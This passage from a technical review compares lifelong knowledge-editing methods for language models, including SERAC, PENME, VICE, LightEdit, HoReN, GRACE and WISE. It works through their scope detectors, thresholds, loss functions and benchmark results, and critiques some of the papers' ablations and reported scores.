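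With ten edits to a 770-million-parameter T5, SERAC scored 0.986 for generalisation and 0.991 for locality on ZsRE. A simple lookup on the model's own averaged hidden states, with one fixed radius, scored 0.944 and 0.949. On a harder set with near misses, true-or-false questions and questions about what the edit implies, SERAC scored 0.913 and 0.972, and the lookup 0.515 and 0.868. Some of this wider gap arises because the lookup can only return the stored answer, which is never right for a true-or-false question, so that part doesn't reflect how well it detects scope.

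Most of SERAC's own errors came from misjudging scope. On the hard in-scope queries, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the answering model 98.7%. The answering model got only 4% of near misses right, so nearly every near miss that the classifier wrongly sent to it would have received a wrong answer.

Rizwan and colleagues later measured far lower scores for SERAC, with 0.357 for generalisation and 0.114 for locality on 1,000 ZsRE edits in Llama-2-7b. More edits give a classifier more chances to make mistakes, but other rows for SERAC look unreliable. Its edit success on T5-small was 0.017, which they attributed to that model's weaker reasoning. But SERAC's base model neither judges scope nor answers in-scope queries, and the answering model in the original question-answering tests was a T5-small. The same three scores appear for SERAC on both datasets and for fine-tuning on ZsRE,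 so a copying or configuration error seems more likely.

### Why GRACE's designers tested Defer instead

Hartvigsen and colleagues did not run SERAC itself. In their setting, an editor receives only a failed prompt and its correct answer. They argue that collecting the training edits and equivalent wordings that SERAC requires is often too expensive.

Defer, a reduced version of this method, attaches two one-layer networks to the edited layer. One reads the incoming hidden state and estimates whether to leave the original model alone, and the other produces a new output for the layer. Both train only on the edits, as they arrive. Deeper networks overfitted quickly.

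After 1,000 edits to T5, Defer scored 0.31 on the edits and 0.72 on the original test questions. The unedited model got exactly the same scores, so Defer had either learned to change almost nothing or forgotten what it had learned. On the court documents, Defer scored 0.41 on the edits and 0.33 on the original data, worse than the unedited BERT's 0.55 and 0.99.

Unlike SERAC, Defer is never trained on queries it should reject, and it keeps no separate record of each edit, so every new edit changes the same two networks. Its failure suggests that a detector of this kind can't learn scope from a stream of single corrections. GRACE outperforms Defer, but that isn't evidence that it would outperform a SERAC with proper training data.

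### PENME's projection network

Rizwan and colleagues' editor, PENME, applies this kind of training to hidden states. Like GRACE, it has a codebook of keys, but it keeps exactly one key per edit and passes each hidden state through a small projection network before comparing it with the keys. The hidden states come from the feed-forward output of the model's second layer, where lexical bias was low.

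The projection network has two layers, with a ReLU and batch normalisation (a rescaling step that steadies training) between them. Each layer's output is as long as its input. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the two matrices hold about 34 million weights, roughly as many numbers as 4,100 GRACE entries with keys of that length. The network stays the same size however many edits follow.

Training compares an edit prompt with one other prompt at a time. If *d* is the distance between their projected vectors, the loss for the pair is

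$$L=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 d^2 & \text{if the other prompt is a paraphrase}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,[\max(0,\;m-d)]^2 & \text{if it is a near miss or another edit.}\end{cases}$$

The first line pulls paraphrases towards their edit, most strongly when they are far away. The second pushes other prompts away, but only until they are a distance *m*, the margin, from the edit. With *m* = 40, the value chosen for GPT2-XL, a near miss at distance 25 adds ½ × 15² = 112.5 to the loss, and one at distance 45 adds nothing. Without this cutoff, training could keep lowering the loss by pushing distant prompts even further away. The margin still has to be large enough, since reducing it from 40 to 10 in a tuning experiment lowered generalisation from 0.967 to 0.634 and locality from 0.977 to 0.831.

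Even when training pushes near misses away, a paraphrase of one edit can lie close to the key of another and retrieve the wrong answer. PENME's training therefore also separates edits whose vectors are similar, and separates edits from the most similar paraphrases of other edits. A similarity cutoff of 0.75 left few pairs of edits to train on and made training unstable, whereas 0.6 gave more pairs and steadier results.

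On 500 held-out CounterFact examples, the projection reduced how often a near miss was closer than the rephrasing, from 11% to zero for Llama-2-7b and from 46% to 6.4% for T5-small.

### One threshold for each edit

PENME gives every edit its own deferral radius, which it calculates from the training paraphrases:

$$\delta_i=\max_j\lVert x_i-p_{ij}\rVert+\tau.$$

Here *xᵢ* is the projected vector of edit *i*, each *pᵢⱼ* is the projected vector of one of its paraphrases, and *τ* is an allowance for wordings that were not in the training data. Rizwan and colleagues chose *τ* by searching values between 0.05 and 0.20.

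Suppose an edit in Llama-2-7b has four training paraphrases, at distances of 0.15, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.34 from its key. Their average is 0.24, the same as the average in the real training data. With *τ* = 0.10, the radius is 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.44. A new rephrasing at 0.40 triggers the edit, and one at 0.50 misses it. A near miss at 1.38, the average for new near misses, is safely outside. (The margin of 40 is on a different scale. The paper divides *τ* by 100 in one of its plots, and probably did the same with these distances.)

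A single outlying paraphrase can make the radius much larger. The furthest training paraphrase for Llama-2-7b was 0.829 from its edit, which gives a radius of 0.929 with the same *τ*. The closest new near miss was 0.616 from its edit. If both belonged to the same edit, the near miss would trigger it. An operator who cares more about locality could instead set the radius just below the distance to the nearest training near miss, an option that Rizwan and colleagues mention but did not adopt.

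The projection has evidently not removed all the lexical bias, although they conclude that shared words are no longer the problem and blame the remaining misfires on large radii. They report word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT2-XL, queries that wrongly triggered an edit had an overlap of about 0.26 with that edit, compared with 0.10 between correctly rejected queries and their nearest edit. In T5-small, the figures were 0.57 and 0.10. Large radii probably do cause misfires as well.

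### Results on familiar and new edits

In the main test, the projection network trained on all the edits at once, along with some of their paraphrases and near misses, and was then tested on other paraphrases and near misses of the same edits. In a second test, closer to lifelong editing, the network trained on 2,000 separate CounterFact examples and then stayed frozen while new edits arrived one at a time. There were 2,000 test edits for CounterFact and 1,000 for ZsRE.

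| Model | Projection network | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact locality | ZsRE generalisation | ZsRE locality |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b | trained on the edits | 0.906 | 0.869 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| | frozen | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.792 | 0.716 |
| GPT2-XL | trained on the edits | 0.875 | 0.847 | 0.940 | 0.957 |
| | frozen | 0.768 | 0.850 | 0.768 | 0.733 |
| T5-small | trained on the edits | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
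| | frozen | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.550 | 0.615 |

GRACE's generalisation on the CounterFact edits in Llama-2-7b was 0.002, although its locality was higher, at 0.997. In separate runs with up to 5,000 edits, PENME's scores for the two larger models dipped slightly between 1,000 and 2,000 edits and then hardly changed.

A locality of 0.869 means that about one near miss in eight triggered an edit. Editing seems to affect ordinary tasks much less. PENME left Llama-2-7b's scores on sentiment classification and summarisation unchanged, but lowered its accuracy on an inference task from 0.648 to 0.643, or about ten fewer correct answers in 2,000.

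With a frozen network, locality on new CounterFact edits held up and generalisation fell by 5 to 11 points, so the projection had learned something about paraphrase that applied beyond its training edits. On ZsRE, generalisation fell to between 0.55 and 0.79, and locality fell too. Rizwan and colleagues call this robust, but the locality scores make that hard to accept. ZsRE's unrelated questions are so easy to separate from the edits that GRACE scored 1.000 on them in GPT2-XL without any training. PENME, trained on CounterFact, wrongly applied an edit to more than a quarter of them. One likely reason is that CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The twin city of Cologne is", while ZsRE consists of questions.

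The results with the network frozen are more relevant to lifelong editing. An operator could retrain the network after each batch of edits, but that would change every key, so the codebook would need new keys and radii each time.

### What PENME's success rate measures

PENME's reliability is 1.000 on every model and dataset because of its design. The codebook stores each new answer as text, and when a query matches a key, PENME stops the model and returns that text. An edit prompt always matches its own key unless another edit has an identical key.

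Generalisation in these tests likewise means only that a rephrasing reached the right key and fell within its radius, not that a replacement vector produced the answer. If PENME's detector found the right entry for 90.6% of rephrasings and a replacement vector then worked for 90% of those, generalisation would be about 82%. Rizwan and colleagues note that such a codebook could store vectors instead, but they did not test one. Detecting the query at an early layer should not prevent this, since an editor could recognise it at layer 2 and change the hidden state at a later layer.

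Returning stored text works for a short answer but not for a request to write a paragraph. For paragraphs, Rizwan and colleagues put the retrieved fact into the prompt and let the model write the response. In one sample, Llama-2-7b kept to the edited fact that Dresden is the twin city of Shanghai, then added that both cities had once belonged to the German Empire.

### Scope verification in VICE

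Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, use a trained detector for questions about images. Their editor, VICE, retrieves the most similar stored edit and checks whether the similarity is high enough to use it. If so, VICE adds the edit and some worked examples to the prompt of an unchanged model.

VICE takes image and text features from CLIP, a frozen model that represents both, and passes them through a small two-layer network. The result is a vector *z* of length 1 for the query, which VICE compares with a vector *aⱼ* for each edit. Two losses train the network, one for each step. For a query that belongs to edit *i*, the retrieval loss is

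$$-\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot a_i/0.07)}{\sum_j \exp(z\cdot a_j/0.07)},$$

which falls as the query becomes more similar to its own edit than to the others in the training batch. For out-of-scope queries, the second loss penalises any similarity above 0.5 to the closest edit. VICE then requires a similarity of at least 0.65 before it applies an edit, which leaves some room for error. Every edit has the same threshold.

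On one benchmark of image questions, using raw CLIP features instead of the trained network lowered locality on image questions from 0.98 to 0.76 after 1,000 edits. Generalisation to reworded questions fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. Locality on text-only questions was perfect either way, but that test is almost trivial because every edit includes an image and those questions don't.

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 increased locality on image questions from 75.0% to 97.2% and lowered generalisation to new images from 98.4% to 96.9%. At 0.85, generalisation dropped to 65.3%. One threshold for all edits worked well here, but the out-of-scope images were mostly unrelated to the edits, so near misses might still need separate thresholds.

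VICE's tests also measure separately whether the detector finds the right edit and whether the model then answers correctly. For reworded questions, the right edit ranked first 98.5% of the time, and the similarity passed the threshold 98.0% of the time. At least 96.5% of these questions therefore received the right edit, but only about 88% got the right answer, so most of the errors occurred even though the detector had found the right edit.

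### Reading the query and the edit together

LightEdit, the editor in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, returns to the SERAC option that needs more computation. It stores edits as text, and a standard search model retrieves the five that best match a query. A second model, XLM-RoBERTa, reads the query alongside each of the five and scores the edit's relevance. LightEdit puts every edit that scores at least 0.5 into the prompt. If none does, the unedited model receives the original query.

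This second check provides most of the protection for unrelated answers. It raised locality on ZsRE from 0.46, when all five retrieved edits went into the prompt, to 0.997.

LightEdit's relevance model was less accurate on near misses. It classified all 1,000 unseen ZsRE examples correctly, but only 83% of those from CounterFact. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in LLaMA-3.1-8B, LightEdit's generalisation was 0.81 and its locality 0.98, which suggests that the relevance model's mistakes were mostly missed edits. The relevance model was trained on only 1,000 sampled examples, in one pass. On UniEdit, a benchmark absent from that training, LightEdit's generalisation was 0.83 and its locality 0.92. That is better transfer than PENME's frozen network achieved on ZsRE, though the benchmarks differ. XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on language before it saw any edits, whereas PENME's projection network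 is trained from scratch.

### The price of the training data

The detectors differ in whether they need examples once or for every edit.

| Editor | Examples for training the detector | Needed for each new edit |
|:---|:---|:---|
| GRACE | none | prompt and edit target |
| SERAC | a set of other edits, with queries in and out of scope | prompt and edit target |
| PENME, retrained | paraphrases and near misses for every stored edit | paraphrases, near misses and another training run |
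| PENME, frozen | paraphrases and near misses for other edits | paraphrases, to set the radius |
| VICE | the benchmark's training questions | image, prompt and edit target |
| LightEdit | 1,000 examples from three benchmarks | prompt and edit target |

Hartvigsen and colleagues' objection is strongest against the retrained version of PENME. For 2,000 CounterFact edits, that version used 8,000 paraphrases and half of the near misses that the dataset supplies. Someone fixing an urgent error in a deployed model has one failed prompt and may not want to wait for this much data. A language model can now write the paraphrases in seconds, but the operator still has to check that each one asks the same question, so the delay matters more than the expense.

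SERAC, VICE and LightEdit need their training examples only once. After that, a new edit requires no more examples from the operator than it does with GRACE. GRACE's ability to work from a single example is an advantage when no suitable training set exists, such as in a specialised field or a language with few resources. Where one does exist, GRACE's very low generalisation on decoder-only models seems a large drawback to accept just to avoid one training run.

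Choosing the near misses is harder, because the detector learns from them what counts as a different question. CounterFact's near misses change only the subject, so a detector trained on them learns to tell subjects apart. It gets little training in rejecting a question about Cologne's mayor when the edit concerns Cologne's twin city. CounterFact's locality test also changes only the subject, so a detector with this weakness could still score high. An operator who expects several edits about one subject should include questions about other facts on the same subject in both the training data and the test.

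## Changing how queries and keys are compared

HoReN, which Fang and colleagues published in May 2026, differs from GRACE mainly in how it compares a query with the stored keys. Unlike trained scope detectors, it doesn't need examples of paraphrases and near misses.

### How HoReN handles a query

The codebook sits at one late layer. When a question arrives, HoReN does the following:

1. It averages the vectors entering that layer over the last 60% of the prompt's tokens (the last 50% for LLaMA-3-8B).
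2. It divides the average by its own length. The resulting query vector *q* has length 1, as does every key.
3. It moves *q* a short way towards the stored keys, with the nearest keys pulling hardest, and rescales the result to length 1.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between the moved query and every key. If the highest value exceeds a threshold *c*, that key's entry applies.
5. It adds the entry's stored vector to the layer's output at the positions where the model generates the answer. If no key passes the threshold, the output stays as it was.

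The third step uses the formulas

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_j}},\qquad u=\frac{\sum_i p_i k_i}{\lVert\sum_i p_i k_i\rVert},\qquad q'=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,q+\gamma u}{\lVert(1-\gamma)\,q+\gamma u\rVert}.$$

The weights *pᵢ* add up to 1, and *u* is the weighted average of the keys, rescaled to length 1. The sharpness *β* is 20, which strongly favours the nearest keys. The damping *γ* is 0.1, so the new query is nine parts old query and one part average. HoReN takes this step once. (One description of the settings gives *γ* as 0.01, but the published results fit 0.1 much better.)

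The step comes from modern Hopfield networks, a kind of memory in which repeated updates move a noisy input towards a stored pattern. Fang and colleagues treat a rephrased question as a noisy version of the edit prompt.

HoReN stores each new key as it was before the third step. If it stored the moved version, every new key would be closer to the existing ones. Later keys would then move towards that cluster, and the gaps between edits would gradually shrink. The edit prompt still passes the threshold easily, because its cosine with its own key starts at 1 and one step cannot lower that below 0.99.

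### A query that just misses

Suppose the codebook has two keys at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.80. A rephrasing of the first edit produces the query (0.788, 0.616). Its cosine with the first key is 0.788, so without the step the query would not match that key.

The two cosines differ by 0.172. Multiplying this difference by 20 gives about 3.4, so the first key gets about 31 times the weight of the second (0.969 against 0.031). The weighted average of the two keys, rescaled to length 1, is very close to the first key. Adding 0.9 times the query to 0.1 times this average gives (0.809, 0.557), which becomes (0.824, 0.567) when rescaled to length 1. Its cosine with the first key is about 0.82, so the edit now applies.

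When one key has nearly all the weight, *u* is practically that key, and a query with cosine *s* ends up at

$$s'=\frac{0.9\,s+0.1}{\sqrt{0.82+0.18\,s}}.$$

This exceeds 0.80 whenever *s* exceeds about 0.76. In that case, taking the step has the same effect as skipping it and lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.76. The same calculation for every threshold in the paper gives:

| Models | Threshold | Equivalent threshold without the step |
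|:---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SEA-LION-32B | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The equivalence weakens as the codebook fills up. If a query has cosine *s* with its own key and cosine *r* with each of the others, its own key's weight among *C* keys is

$$\frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-\beta(s-r)}}.$$

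With invented values of *s* = 0.82 and *r* = 0.40, the matching key gets 82% of the weight when there are 1,000 keys but only 8% when there are 50,000. The sharpness stays at 20 regardless of the number of edits, so in a very large codebook the step may pull mainly towards a blend of many keys.

If an operator has corrected the same question three times, the influence of the three nearly identical keys also adds up. A query slightly closer to some other key can then end up closer to those three as a group, which changing the threshold could not cause.

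### Unrelated questions and the number of steps

A question unrelated to any edit should be about equally far from all the keys, which makes its weights nearly even. Fang and colleagues argue that the damped step barely moves such a query, because the average key has only a small component in any one direction. But HoReN scales that average to length 1 before mixing it in, so an even blend moves the query about as much as a single key would.

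With 100 keys at right angles to one another and a query with a cosine of 0.05 to each, one step turns the query by about 5 degrees, more than the 3.4 degrees the rephrasing turned in the two-key example. Yet the query's cosine with each key rises only from 0.05 to 0.058. Unrelated questions are protected because they start far from the threshold and don't move towards any particular key. This protection is weaker if the keys all resemble one another, because their average is then fairly close to every one of them.

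Repeating the step is more dangerous. The paper proves a result about the plain Hopfield update, which replaces *q* with the weighted average of the keys, without damping or rescaling. It defines an energy

$$E(q)=\tfrac12\lVert q\rVert^2-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_i}$$

and shows that every update lowers it by at least half the square of the distance moved. The energy has a minimum, so the moves must shrink towards zero, and the query settles at a point that equals its own weighted average of the keys. Such a point always lies among the keys, whatever the question was. The golden boot question would end up there just as a rephrasing about Berkner Island would.

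This is a good warning, but it doesn't prove that unrelated questions would trigger edits, since an average of many keys can still be at a wide angle from each of them. It also doesn't show that one step is the right number. A companion result bounds the smallest move among the first *N* updates by 2/√*N*, but for one update that bound is 2, which holds for any two vectors no longer than 1.

The experiments are better evidence. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, locality on ZsRE was 1.00 with one step, about 0.95 with two, between 0.55 and 0.65 with four, and below 0.10 with eight. Generalisation hardly changed between one step and two.

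These figures also suggest that the damping was 0.1. One step can turn a query by at most arcsin(*γ*/(1 − *γ*)), which is 6.4 degrees for 0.1 and 0.6 degrees for 0.01. At 0.01, eight steps would turn a query by less than 5 degrees, which seems far too little to change more than 90% of unrelated answers.

### The ablation and its missing control

Fang and colleagues changed the comparison one piece at a time on LLaMA-3.1-8B with ZsRE questions to find out which part of the method matters. All versions in the first three rows averaged the last 60% of tokens.

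| Comparison | Generalisation, 100 edits | Generalisation, 500 edits | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight-line distance, as in GRACE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Unit length, no step | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Unit length and one step (HoReN) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| One step without unit length | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

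Another version of this ablation, which doesn't mention matched averaging, has 0.05, 0.24 and 0.93 for the first three rows after 1,000 edits.

The last row shows that the step fails without scaling. Locality was 0.08 after only 100 edits, so almost every unrelated question got a changed answer. The threshold is a likely cause, because without scaling the comparison is an inner product, which grows with the length of the vectors. For two vectors of length 10, an inner product of 0.85 requires a cosine of only 0.0085, so if the threshold stayed the same, nearly any query could pass.

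The jump from 0.33 to 0.93 is harder to interpret. The ablation keeps the threshold fixed, at 0.85 for this model, but the step works much like a lower threshold, so the comparison is partly between a strict cutoff and a looser one. The natural control would be to switch the step off and try lower thresholds, such as 0.82 and 0.80. The paper and its appendices include sweeps over the number of steps and the share of tokens, but not this one. Fang and colleagues say they chose each model's threshold by ablation but don't report the results, whereas Wang and colleagues published their threshold sweep for VICE.

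The geometry limits what the step can have done. Since it turns a query by at most 6.4 degrees, no rephrasing with a cosine below about 0.79 can reach 0.85. If the step was the only difference between the two runs, roughly 60% of all rephrasings must have had cosines between 0.79 and 0.85, leaving aside any that had previously matched the wrong entry. That is a narrow band to hold so many questions. (With a damping of 0.01, they would all have to lie between 0.845 and 0.85, which isn't credible.)

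If the band is real, a plain threshold of 0.79 would have recognised nearly all the same rephrasings, but it is unclear whether it would have preserved locality as well. If the band isn't real, something else differed between the runs, possibly GRACE's splitting rule, which may still have been tightening the limits around keys in the version without the step. That version's generalisation fell from 0.41 to 0.33 as edits accumulated. A fixed threshold would not obviously cause this drop, but the larger tests also included different questions. A histogram of the cosines between rephrasings and their own keys would answer most of these questions.

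### What the results imply about missed rephrasings

Removing vector length accounts for only part of HoReN's improvement over GRACE. The rest of the improvement suggests that most rephrasings were already closest to the right key but lay just outside the limit. So for ZsRE questions on this model, the raw hidden states seem better than GRACE's scores suggest. An operator may only need to measure angles and choose the right cutoff.

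The choice of tokens matters more than GRACE's results indicated, where averaging more tokens barely helped. In HoReN, using only the last 10% to 30% of tokens gave a generalisation of 0.47 to 0.67 after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.93 for the last 60%. For a ten-token question, the last 10% is a single token. The suspicion in the WISE paper that the last token makes a poor key therefore seems partly right, but a better choice of tokens makes much difference only if the comparison between queries and keys also works.

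Using too many tokens was also harmful. With 80% or more, locality fell to between 0.74 and 0.84, which Fang and colleagues attribute to edit prompts and unrelated questions sharing the same openings. Shared openings could be a serious problem in a deployed model. If a 500-token system prompt comes before a 12-token question, the last 60% of the input is about 307 tokens, and 295 of them belong to the system prompt, so all queries would look much alike. An operator would probably have to average over the user's question alone, which the paper doesn't test.

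These experiments don't test lexical bias, because ZsRE's locality questions rarely resemble its edits. A looser cutoff does little harm there, but it could do much more where locality questions often resemble edits. On WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions are closely related to the edits, HoReN's locality was only 0.65 after 1,000 edits.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution about cosine matching. It compares the cosine similarity of two related questions' last-layer hidden states with how closely people's answers to them agree. Some pairs with similar hidden states had very different answers. If one question in such a pair is the edit prompt, a cosine threshold strict enough to reject the other would also reject any rephrasing equally far from the prompt.

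### Fifty thousand edits, and other models

In the largest test of HoReN, Fang and colleagues made 50,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. The edits came from a pool of 75,658 ZsRE-style examples, each with its own rephrasing and locality question. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalisation above 0.91 throughout, while locality fell to 0.89. No other editor in the comparison had an overall score above 0.9 at 10,000 edits, and none ran beyond that point.

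Results on other models go up to 10,000 edits. Reliability was at least 0.99 on all of these:

| Model | Generalisation, 2,000 edits | Generalisation, 10,000 edits | Locality, 10,000 edits |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SEA-LION-32B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

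Fang and colleagues attribute the weaker scores on GPT-OSS-20B to a wider angle between edit prompts and rephrasings in that model. Another possible reason is that its keys are a different kind of vector, because its codebook is attached to a matrix in the attention step rather than to a feed-forward matrix, as in the other models. The threshold of 0.80 may also be too strict. Locality was 1.00 after 2,000 edits, which leaves some room to lower the threshold.

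The smallest model tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.79 on generalisation and 0.94 on reliability after 1,000 edits. Every published score for HoReN so far seems to come from Fang and colleagues themselves.

They acknowledge that the threshold and the share of tokens must both be chosen for each model, and that thresholds differ widely between model families. For a new model, they suggest starting from its family's usual threshold and, if necessary, trying four thresholds on 30 edits. They call the 60% rule an empirical heuristic and propose learning which tokens to use.

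### Outdated entries

HoReN handles a conflicting edit by adding a new entry beside the old one, which is risky when the two keys are almost identical. *TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested Hopfield retrieval, though not HoReN itself, on edited questions that combine several facts. Hopfield retrieval gave contradictory answers 24% of the time while outdated facts remained in the store, and never after they were removed.

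TANSAR keeps the old fact but adds a rule that marks it as false. Retrieval then rejects any chain of facts that breaks a rule. This lowered contradictions from 25.1% to 0.5%. A HoReN codebook could mark old entries in a similar way.

Abdulla and colleagues also point out that the weights in Hopfield retrieval depend on one another because they must add up to 1. Adding or deleting one stored item therefore changes the contribution of every other item. Although each edit in HoReN has its own entry, deleting one slightly changes how the step moves every query. The effect should be tiny for most queries, but a rephrasing close to the threshold could gain or lose its edit when an operator deletes a different one.

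### Other changes to the keys

TANSAR also subtracts the average of all stored vectors from each key before scaling it to length 1. Text vectors tend to share a large common component, which makes even unrelated texts look similar, and subtracting the average removes it. The subtraction needs no training and might help a codebook of hidden states for the same reason, but nobody seems to have tried it in HoReN. The average changes as edits arrive, so the editor would have to keep the original vectors and recompute the keys from time to time. TANSAR as a whole does need training, because it takes its keys from a separate text model and learns a map from the language model's hidden states to those keys.

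Singh's INLAY compares questions using a separate paraphrase model instead of the language model's hidden states, so its stored keys remain usable if an operator replaces the language model. To save space, it compresses the paraphrase model's vectors with a fixed random matrix. Singh preferred this to a learned compression, which would have to change as new kinds of edits arrived and would then invalidate every stored key.

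After 5,000 CounterFact edits in Qwen2.5-7B, INLAY's generalisation was 0.88 and its locality was 0.82. This is a harder test of the lookup than HoReN's ablation on ZsRE because CounterFact includes near misses. HoReN has no published CounterFact results, so it is unclear whether comparing raw hidden states by angle can match an encoder built for paraphrases.

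## Storing trained modules in place of single vectors

One stored vector is enough to produce a short answer such as "South America", but it may not be enough for a paragraph. Wang and colleagues tested this on the biographies from the original GRACE experiments, where each edit target is a whole sentence. They used larger models and left out samples longer than 254 tokens. The table gives perplexity on the edit targets (lower is better) for GRACE and WISE, which trains edits into a whole matrix.

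| Edits | GRACE, LLaMA-2-7B | WISE, LLaMA-2-7B | GRACE, Mistral-7B | WISE, Mistral-7B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.21 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 8.67 | 1.04 | 5.97 | 2.56 |
| 100 | 9.67 | 1.14 | 9.53 | 1.31 |
| 600 | 9.34 | 3.12 | 9.57 | 5.21 |

A perplexity of 9.34 means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 11% on average (the geometric mean). The probability is 32% at a perplexity of 3.12, and 4% in the unedited LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 27.4. GRACE's score on LLaMA-2-7B hardly changes between 10 and 600 edits, which fits the idea that each vector is inadequate on its own. Fine-tuning with a penalty on forgetting also beat GRACE after 600 edits, with a perplexity of 4.56, though its locality was only 0.24.

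Vector size may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues kept GRACE's original learning rate, so some vectors may have trained badly. In tests by Luo and colleagues on WikiBigEdit, GRACE's perplexity on the edits was 1.00 in LLaMA-3-8B and 16.88 in Qwen2-7B. The vectors are similar in size in both models, so size can't explain that difference.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, provide stronger evidence against a hard limit. They made 1,000 edits with paragraph-length targets to LLaMA-3.1-8B and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their word sequences overlap with the target, from 0 to 1. GRACE scored 0.76 on the edit prompts but only 0.14 on rephrasings, while WISE scored 0.66 and 0.62. One vector can evidently reproduce much of a paragraph, at least in this model. GRACE's larger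 problem was again the lookup.

### WISE: edits in a copied matrix

WISE copies *W*₂, the second matrix of one feed-forward block, and trains the edits into the copy, *W*₂′, while the original stays frozen. Each query goes through either *W*₂ or *W*₂′. In LLaMA-2-7B, each matrix has about 45 million entries, compared with 4,096 in one of GRACE's replacement vectors.

To choose between them, WISE computes how much the copy would change the block's output:

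$$s(x)=\lVert (W_2'-W_2)\,a(x)\rVert,$$

where *a*(*x*) is the activation vector that enters the matrix. Before the first edit the two matrices are identical, so every query scores zero. Training must then raise the score for edit prompts and keep it low for everything else. For an edit prompt *x* and an unrelated text *u*, the routing loss is

$$L_a=\max(0,\,s(u)-\alpha)+\max(0,\,\beta-s(x))+\max\bigl(0,\,\gamma-[s(x)-s(u)]\bigr),$$

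with *α* = 5, *β* = 20 and *γ* = 10. WISE adds this to the usual loss for producing the edit target, so the same matrix learns both the answer and when to give it.

Suppose the edit prompt scores 14 and the unrelated text scores 7. The first term is 2 because the unrelated text scores 2 above 5. The second is 6 because the edit prompt scores 6 below 20. The third is 3 because the gap between the scores is 7, which is 3 less than 10. Once the scores reach 20 and 5, the gap is 15 and all three terms are zero.

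The threshold *ε* is the lowest score that any edit prompt received during editing. A query that scores above it goes through the copy. If three edits score 24, 21 and 17, the threshold is 17, so a rephrasing that scores 19 uses the copy and one that scores 15 gets the old answer.

A minimum can only fall as edits arrive, so one badly trained edit makes the router more permissive for every query. This did no visible harm on ZsRE, where almost all unrelated questions scored below 10. But those questions were easy to reject, and Wang and colleagues didn't test questions that resemble an edit but shouldn't be affected by it. WISE also needs unrelated text during editing, though any ordinary text should do.

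### Keeping edits apart inside one matrix

Edits that share a matrix can overwrite one another. To limit this, WISE divides the edits into two groups and trains a separate copy of the matrix on each group. Training can change only a random 20% of the entries in each copy, so about 4% of the entries (0.2 × 0.2) can change in both.

WISE then merges the two copies with an existing method, TIES-Merging, which discards the smallest changes, picks a direction (up or down) for each entry and averages only the changes in that direction. If one group raised an entry by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1, the merged entry rises by 0.3, whereas a plain average would raise it by 0.1. In a test with 100 edits, reliability was 0.85 with TIES-Merging and 0.63 with plain averaging.

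With five groups of 20% each, allowing them to overlap raised reliability after 1,000 edits from 0.64 to 0.73. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared entries act as anchors for the merge.

### What WISE achieves, and how its router affects the scores

These are the ZsRE results on LLaMA-2-7B:

| Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
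| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GRACE's generalisation after the same 1,000 edits was 0.08. WISE does nearly as well on rephrased questions as on the edit prompts, so most of its failures come from not storing the answer correctly rather than from not recognising the question.

Removing the routing loss raised reliability after 1,000 edits from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalisation from 0.72 to 0.79, but lowered locality from 1.00 to 0.72. The routing loss may reduce reliability and generalisation because the two losses push the same weights in different directions, or because the router rejects some edited questions.

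Part of the generalisation comes from varied training contexts. For each edit, Wang and colleagues had the model generate ten short random texts and put them before the prompt. Without these texts, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.15 lower and generalisation 0.17 lower. They used the same technique with the other editors, but it can do little for an editor that fails to find its edits.

WISE's published mistakes suggest that the scores are too high. When asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, the edited model produced "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the edit target, "Aki Kaurismäki". On a rephrased question, it produced "Lestan Province" instead of "Golestan Province". A model generating freely would be unlikely to recover the right surname after such a start, but teacher forcing would produce this pattern. Fang and colleagues let the model generate freely and measured lower scores for WISE.

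The extra matrix adds 0.64% to the model's parameters and about 3% to its response time, however many edits it holds.

### Several copies, and the return of the lookup

A single copy eventually fills up. WISE can then start another and send each query to the highest-scoring copy, if that score passes the threshold. The router must then decide both whether any edit applies and which copy to use.

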